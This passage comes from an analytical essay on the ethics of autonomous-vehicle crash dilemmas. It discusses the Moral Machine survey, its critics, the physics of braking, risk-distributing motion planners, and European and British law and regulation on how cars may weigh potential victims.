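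Researchers could ask about policies directly, as Bigman and Gray did, and their respondents mostly preferred equal treatment. A better survey would also show the expected number of victims in each group over a year. Even that survey would treat the options as fixed, and Jaques argues that they are not. A city can add guardrails, place crossings where people need them and make sure drivers and pedestrians can see each other. For the crashes that remain, she suggests that a rule based on chance may be fairer than one that favors some groups over others.

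Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, argue that trolley cases are both used and dismissed too easily. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to devote half of the training data to unavoidable crashes, so that the car chooses well in them. The other wants to train the car only on ordinary driving, because training on crashes could make it worse at avoiding them.

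Some invented numbers show how the second programmer could be right. Suppose the car with crash training always hits the smaller group and has 160 unavoidable crashes a year, each killing two people, for a total of 320 deaths. The car without crash training sometimes hits the larger group and kills three people per crash on average, but it has only 100 such crashes a year, for a total of 300 deaths. A programmer who learned from the trolley problem to save the most lives should choose the car without crash training.

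Basl and Behrends conclude that a dilemma can help test a principle without showing how a car should behave in a similar-looking crash. Their example, though, assumes that training a car for emergencies makes it worse at ordinary driving, which is plausible when one learned system handles both. A car with a separate emergency program might avoid the trade-off.

### Brakes, sensors and rare crashes

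De Freitas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that the dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. For the site's standard case to occur, a car must be moving too fast towards a crossing with failed brakes and no other way to stop, and the pedestrians must stay where they are.

Engineers have a simpler answer for most emergencies, which is to brake. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that a car facing such a situation should perform its best emergency stop. Tyres have limited grip, which braking and steering must share, so a hard swerve makes it harder to slow down. Braking also makes a supposedly certain death less certain. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 8 metres away, the car still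 hits her, but at about 29 km/h, a speed that many pedestrians survive.

Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, told The Guardian in 2016 that the right response to such a dilemma would almost always be to brake hard, because the car detects what is straight ahead more reliably and controls braking more precisely than swerving. This was one engineer's general description, made before the company had a commercial service, and it doesn't show what any current car's software does in a particular crash.

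Braking can't resolve every case. Brakes can fail, though rarely, and a car's brakes can't stop another vehicle. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can avoid the truck only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Braking would leave the passengers in the truck's path.

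The car also has to identify whom it is about to hit. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Its software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A system that struggled to recognise a pedestrian could hardly have identified her profession or criminal record. Better sensors won't solve this problem, because social status is often invisible. Jaques notes that some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear expensive suits.

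*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* quotes the Moral Machine's creators acknowledging that the dilemmas treat the characters and outcomes as 100% certain. They defend this simplification as normal in an experiment, because a realistic crash involves so many factors that a researcher could not tell which ones had influenced an answer. They also think rare crashes deserve attention, because even one could badly damage public trust. The few self-driving car crashes so far have received far more coverage than ordinary crashes.

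Some engineers fear that talk of killer cars will frighten the public away from a technology that could save lives. The dilemmas' creators tested this by comparing people who had and hadn't come across such dilemmas before, and by measuring the effect of showing the dilemmas to people for the first time. Neither test gave statistical evidence that the dilemmas made people more negative about self-driving cars.

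*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) likewise rejects the "Not Going to Happen Argument", along with three other arguments that trolley cases are irrelevant. Rarity alone does seem a poor reason to ignore these cases, since airbags also matter in only a tiny share of journeys and their design is still important. But rarity is a good reason not to make them the main focus, because a car's ordinary choices of speed and distance determine how often anyone is in danger. The later paper by De Freitas and colleagues, *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, accordingly turns to testing whether a car behaves sensibly in new driving situations, as people presume human drivers will once they have passed their test.

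### Why a ranking of deaths can't settle a choice of risks

Uncertainty is a more basic problem than imperfect sensors. In the truck case, the car can't know the truck's exact weight, whether its driver will steer back at the last moment, how slippery the road is, or whether the old man will jump aside, so it has to choose between probabilities. Nyholm and Smids observe that many people may refuse to swerve if doing so is certain to kill the old man, but accept swerving if his risk of death is only 1%. They ask what people would say if the risk were 10%.

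As in the earlier choice between endangering a child and endangering a pensioner, a preference between certain deaths doesn't answer that question. Suppose that the five passengers will certainly die if the car stays on course, and that two respondents both count this as a loss of 5. Both think it would be worse to kill the pedestrian, who has nothing to do with the danger. Anna counts his death as a loss of 6 and Ben counts it as a loss of 100. If they multiply each loss by its probability, they reach these verdicts:

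| Pedestrian's risk of death if the car swerves | Anna's expected loss from swerving | Ben's expected loss from swerving | Verdicts, given a loss of 5 from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 100 | both stay |
| 10% | 0.6 | 10 | Anna swerves, Ben stays |
| 1% | 0.06 | 1 | both swerve |

The Moral Machine would show only the first row, where Anna and Ben agree. Anna is willing to swerve when the pedestrian's risk is below 83% (5/6), and Ben when it is below 5% (5/100). From their shared ranking, we can infer only that each has some limit below 100%. If they gave the same answer to every question on the site, a model fitted to their answers would give them identical weights, however many questions they answered.

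Not everyone reasons by multiplying losses and probabilities. Someone who thinks a car must never endanger a bystander would choose "stay" in all three rows. But that person would have trouble accepting any driving, since every journey puts bystanders at some risk.

Basl and Behrends are right that researchers could build probabilities into the questions. In the study by Krügel, which replaced guaranteed outcomes with risks, participants' preferences differed significantly from a policy of simply avoiding collisions. Participants were also willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found between approving of self-sacrificing cars and buying them may be milder when nobody faces certain death.

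The Moral Machine's creators accept that choices between outcomes in which deaths are certain don't solve what they call the *statistical trolley problem*, which concerns small risks over millions of journeys. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Twenty people die under either program, so a preference for saving more lives doesn't help to choose between them. Program A reduces passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%, while program B gives nearly all of the benefit to passengers, reducing their deaths by 99% and cyclist deaths by 5%.

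Such a result can come from an ordinary driving choice, like how much room a car leaves when it passes between a truck and a cyclist, and nobody programs it by answering a dilemma.

### Planning that spreads risk among road users

The main engineering alternative to ranking victims is to make these small risks part of the car's normal planning. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planner of this kind in 2023. It compares many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path *u* and each road user *i*, it estimates the probability of a collision, p, and the harm that the collision would cause, H. The risk is their product:

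Rᵢ(u) = pᵢ(u)·Hᵢ(u).

The planner combines five principles: reducing total risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, taking account of who is responsible for a danger, and limiting the risk that anyone has to accept. A simplified cost function with the first three principles shows how they interact:

J(u) = (sum of everyone's risks) + w·(difference between the risks) + w·(highest individual risk).

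The car takes the path with the lowest cost. Suppose that it is passing a cyclist, with one passenger on board, and can choose between two paths. The risks are in arbitrary units:

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Difference | Highest | Cost with w = 0 | Cost with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| Further from the cyclist | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 15 |

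A car that minimizes only total risk drives close to the cyclist. With the fairness weight w set to 1, it leaves the cyclist more room, which slightly increases total risk but distributes it more fairly. The choice changes at w = 1/7, where both paths score about 9.9.

This approach fits real driving much better than a list of victims. It applies on every journey, needs no sudden switch to an emergency mode, and can use uncertain estimates. Geisslinger and colleagues tested the principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. A simulation can show how the planner distributes estimated risks, but the result on a real road depends on how accurate those estimates are.

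Somebody still has to choose w, which is a moral decision. The equality term favours raising the passenger's risk even when this helps nobody, so the total-risk term is needed to offset it. Personal traits can also return through the estimate of harm, H, because the same collision is more dangerous for a frail old man than for a young one. If H takes account of this, the car will give the older man more room but will be using his age. If H is the same for everyone, the car will treat the two men alike and expose the older one to more danger. Nyholm and Smids note that it is controversial whether such differences should count.

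Public preferences could help set the value of w. But researchers would have to ask people how much extra total risk they would accept for a fairer distribution, a question the Moral Machine did not include.

### Rights, negligence and necessity

Even a perfect survey about risks could support a policy that the law forbids. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and Article 14 bans discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights. Legal critics of the Moral Machine argue that a state would violate these rights if it let manufacturers follow local preferences by programming cars to always strike an old person in one country or always strike a child in another.

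They add that an old person and a child in the path of an ordinary car each have an even chance of survival, which the program would reduce to zero for one of them. This is doubtful, because a car that brakes in its lane hits whoever is standing there, so the chances are rarely even. The argument is stronger without the numbers. A car that ignores age can't give everyone the same chance, but it can ensure that nobody dies *because* they are old.

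Negligence law creates another obstacle. A court asks whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would have. In *Healthcare at Home v The Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court explained that the reasonable person is a legal standard that the court applies, and that witnesses can't establish it by testifying to what they would have done. So a company that programmed its cars to hit a child could not defend itself by showing that most survey respondents in that country would have made the same choice.

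This limits what a survey can prove in court, but a parliament may still consider the survey when it writes a new law. Paulo and colleagues make this point in reply to Harris, who complains that the project ignores existing law. They argue that laws change, and that in a democracy public preferences may properly influence the changes as long as the new laws respect constitutional rights. Laws can also be immoral, so a conflict with current law doesn't show that a preference is wrong.

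Harris relies on an English case from 1884, *R v Dudley and Stephens*, in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to stay alive. The court rejected their defence of necessity and convicted them of murder. Harris concludes that a driverless car can't simply expose innocent road users to death to save its occupants.

Paulo and colleagues answer that the law is less strict in other cases and countries. An English court later permitted doctors to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill the weaker one. German lawyers discuss an ancient example in which a drowning sailor pushes another off a plank that can carry only one of them. German law doesn't justify the act but may excuse it, because demanding that the sailor sacrifice himself would be too much.

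That excuse doesn't easily apply to programming a car. A drowning man acts in terror for his own life, while a programmer decides months ahead and is in no danger. On the conservative reading of German law, only the person whose own life is at stake can claim the excuse. Paulo and colleagues also see this difference, but they conclude that society needs new rules for these crashes because it can now plan for them.

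They also suggest that states may have a duty to choose one victim if the alternative is to let both people die. This seems right when doing nothing would kill everybody. However, it doesn't apply to the Moral Machine's dilemmas. In those, one group survives whatever the car does, so a duty to save whoever can be saved gives no reason to prefer either group.

### What official rules say

The German government's ethics commission published rules for automated driving in 2017. Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between people in an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It forbids those who create the risks of mobility to sacrifice people who are not involved.

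Under the last clause, the car in the truck case apparently may not kill the man on the pavement to save its five passengers, because they chose to travel by car and he did not. The rule is less clear when swerving gives him a 1% risk of death. If that counts as sacrificing him, the rule is extremely strict, and if it doesn't, someone has to decide what level of risk does.

The commission permits a general design that leads to fewer injuries but not a calculation that trades one particular person for two others. The distinction makes some sense if people agree to the design before anyone knows who the victims will be, since the design lowers the risk for all of them. But a car that follows such a design will still end up hitting one person and missing two.

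Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when the car can't avoid all damage. If every option endangers someone's life, the system must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The act has no rule for choosing between one person and several, or between passengers and pedestrians, which helps explain why Paulo and colleagues still call the regulation of dilemmas ambiguous.

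An expert group advising the European Commission took a different approach in its 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. It recommended handling dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk, and reducing the extra danger that vulnerable road users such as cyclists face. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash, but it would accept the behaviour as ethical if this resulted from how the car distributed risk all the time. Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner to fit these recommendations.

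The European Union's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles repeat the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, and also bar vehicles from prioritizing the people inside them over people outside. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 focuses on overall safety and calls for principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car could meet that standard without its makers ranking potential victims.

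As The Outline noted in 2017, the German rules would prohibit the voting system that Procaccia and his colleagues built. To comply, the system would have to treat 18 of its 20 character types identically, as "a person", because they differ only in age, sex, fitness, pregnancy, occupation or social standing. The other two, the dog and the cat, could keep their lower weights. The system might also still be able to consider the number of people, their relation to the car and whether they are crossing legally, though the ban on offsetting victims may rule out considering their number.

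Refitting the model with fewer features would not be enough either, because visitors saw children, executives and homeless people when they chose, and those traits influenced their answers whether or not the model includes them. A new survey that described everybody only as a person would give cleaner evidence on the questions the German commission left open, such as what a car may do to reduce the number of victims.
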